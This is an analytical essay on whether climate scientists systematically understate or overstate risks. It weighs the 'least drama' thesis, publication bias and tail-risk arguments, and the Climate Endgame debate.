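Brysse and colleagues describe a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". They started with earlier reviews that had compared IPCC projections with observations. In those reviews, sea level rise, Arctic ice loss and changes in rainfall in wet regions had been faster than projected, while the temperature projections had been about right. The projections had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost releases.

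One of the reviews, by Pielke in 2008, covered each IPCC report. The 1990 report projected too much warming and sea level rise. The three later reports, taken together, were about right on temperature, but two of them projected too little sea level rise.

Brysse and colleagues then interviewed scientists about two cases. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, and warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release. A severe loss of Arctic ozone did occur in 2011.

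The second case is the IPCC's 2007 projected range for sea-level rise, which left out faster ice flow. The authors knew that ice-sheet models had missed recent changes in West Antarctica. They could have used the models anyway, offered several rough estimates, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Several told the interviewers that their decision was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues think that, lacking good evidence, the authors chose the least alarming option.

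Brysse and colleagues think the cause lies mainly in scientific culture. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a mild one. The usual 95% standard for statistical significance limits false alarms but means some real effects are missed. Political attacks also make scientists more cautious, but Brysse and colleagues don't think these attacks fully explain it. They point out that many geologists resisted the idea that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer.

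The evidence that scientists face pressure to understate risk is stronger than the evidence that they do understate it. The ozone case shows that scientists can suffer professionally for overstating a risk, but the original mistake was still an overstatement. In the ice-sheet case, Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that only later observations can show whether the projection was too low. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* reports that most upper estimates from other studies exceeded the IPCC's. The IPCC was therefore cautious compared with other researchers, but their estimates may have been too high.

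In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt dismissed the examples as "weak tea". He thinks they show a preference for quantities that scientists can calculate, not a fear of drama. He also named scientists whose dramatic predictions had failed, including those who forecast an ice-free Arctic in the 2010s and a group that in 2008 predicted imminent global cooling. Stefan Rahmstorf replied in a comment on the article that such scientists are exceptions, because colleagues ridicule those who make bold claims and consensus reports tend towards what everyone can accept.

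Schmidt's explanation fits the 2007 sea level range well, although leaving out faster ice flow would have lowered the figures whatever the authors' motive.

The choice of evidence is a bigger problem for the thesis. Brysse and colleagues treated a 2009 report, the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, as independent support for a 2007 paper by Rahmstorf's team. They noted that the data overlapped, but Rahmstorf was also an author of both. The timing also favored their thesis, since they wrote in 2012, when Arctic ice had just reached a record low. Summer ice has declined very little since 2005, emissions are well below the highest scenario, and the newest models show faster warming since 1970 than has been observed. Someone repeating the review today would find a more even mix of overestimates and underestimates.

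### The argument that alarm pays

Judith Curry, who co-wrote the Energy Department's review, has long argued that research funding and professional rewards favour alarm. Lomborg makes much the same complaint about campaigners and the media. Critics often support the charge against scientists by quoting the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios". Schneider was describing the conflict between being effective and being honest, and the passage ends, "I hope that means being both."

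Pielke puts more weight on politics. In 2009 more than half of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) described themselves as liberal or very liberal, and 9% as conservative. At its meeting that year, Gore showed a graph of rising disaster numbers as evidence of climate change and told the scientists to get involved in politics. They gave him a standing ovation. Pielke objected that disaster counts can't show a trend in the weather, and the centre that had compiled the counts agreed. Gore withdrew the slide within days.

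This is good evidence that a friendly audience failed to challenge an exaggeration. It is much weaker evidence about climate projections, because AAAS members come from every field of science and people's politics don't necessarily bias their results. Exxon's scientists made similar projections, which is also evidence against a large bias.

The best support for Curry's side is publication bias. Journals prefer findings to non-findings, as Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge, which can inflate published results. Suppose warming has a true effect of 1 on some hazard, and each study measures it with a standard error of 1. Only about 17% of studies will find a statistically significant effect, and their average estimate will be about 2.5. If journals publish only those studies, the literature will exaggerate the effect by about 150%.

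But 83% of the studies found nothing significant. An assessor who counts all of them may conclude that warming has no effect, which is the mistake that Brysse and colleagues worry about. The same 95% standard can therefore lead scientists to overstate a risk if they average the published results, or to miss it if they count how many studies found nothing significant.

Both camps also choose examples after seeing how they turned out. Brysse and colleagues emphasise sea level and ice. Burgess and colleagues cite forecasts from outside climate science, the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. These errors and harms were real, but in a field that has made hundreds of projections, either side can find enough mistakes to fill a paper. Hausfather's survey of early models mostly avoided this problem by using fixed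 rules for inclusion.

### A good best estimate can still leave out the worst

Scientists can be right about the most likely outcome and still neglect unlikely, severe ones. Suppose warming has a 25% chance of reaching 2°C, a 65% chance of reaching 3°C and a 10% chance of reaching 5°C. The average is 2.95°C, so "about 3°C" is an accurate best estimate. But if damage grows with the cube of warming, the 5°C case accounts for 39% of the expected damage, and a report that covered only 3°C would miss much of the risk.

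Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have neglected catastrophic outcomes, including the collapse of societies. They blame the focus on the Paris targets, a scientific culture that errs on the side of least drama, and the difficulty of studying risks that interact. For example, a cyclone that knocks out electricity before a heat wave can do more harm than separate studies of cyclones and heat waves would suggest.

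However, they overstate the risk of high climate sensitivity. They cite an 18% probability that it exceeds 4.5°C, alongside the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If the probability outside that range is split evenly above and below it, at most 17% lies above 4°C, and less than that above 4.5°C.

Burgess and colleagues agree that scientists should study catastrophes, but they think implausible scenarios already get too much attention. They consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end scenario. For its range of warming, they cite damage estimates of about 2 to 15% of world output in 2100. Even with pessimistic economic assumptions, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also warn that exaggeration may harm young people's mental health.

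*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the models behind such damage estimates handle catastrophes poorly, and that strong feedbacks could bring extreme warming without extreme emissions. It lists five places where things could go wrong, from emissions to how societies respond, and calculates that a 1% chance of disaster at each gives a total of about 5%. The 1% is only an illustration. The arithmetic is correct if the five are independent, but if the same events caused trouble in all five places, the total could be as low as 1%.

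The IPCC has considered some extreme outcomes. Its guidance for the 2013 report encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with serious consequences, and that report gave a separate probability for a climate sensitivity above 6°C. Its 2021 report included the separate curve for severe ice-sheet loss. The criticism that the IPCC neglects extremes is stronger for effects on societies than for the physical climate.

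Writers who want to correct the neglect can easily overstate the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Our Climate Projections Miss (Some Assembly Required)* (2026) lists three reasons the problem is worse than recognised: Earth's falling reflectivity, emissions from thawing permafrost and other natural carbon stores, and warming hidden by aerosols. The first two are reasonable concerns, but climate models already include aerosols. The paper also claims that the fall in reflectivity has caused as much warming as all human emissions since the Industrial Revolution. That can't be right for the decline measured since 2000, because more than half of the warming had happened by then.

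It will be a long time before outcomes show how likely the worst cases are. If scientists give a disaster a 5% chance of happening this century, it will probably not happen, whether the true chance is 1% or 10%.
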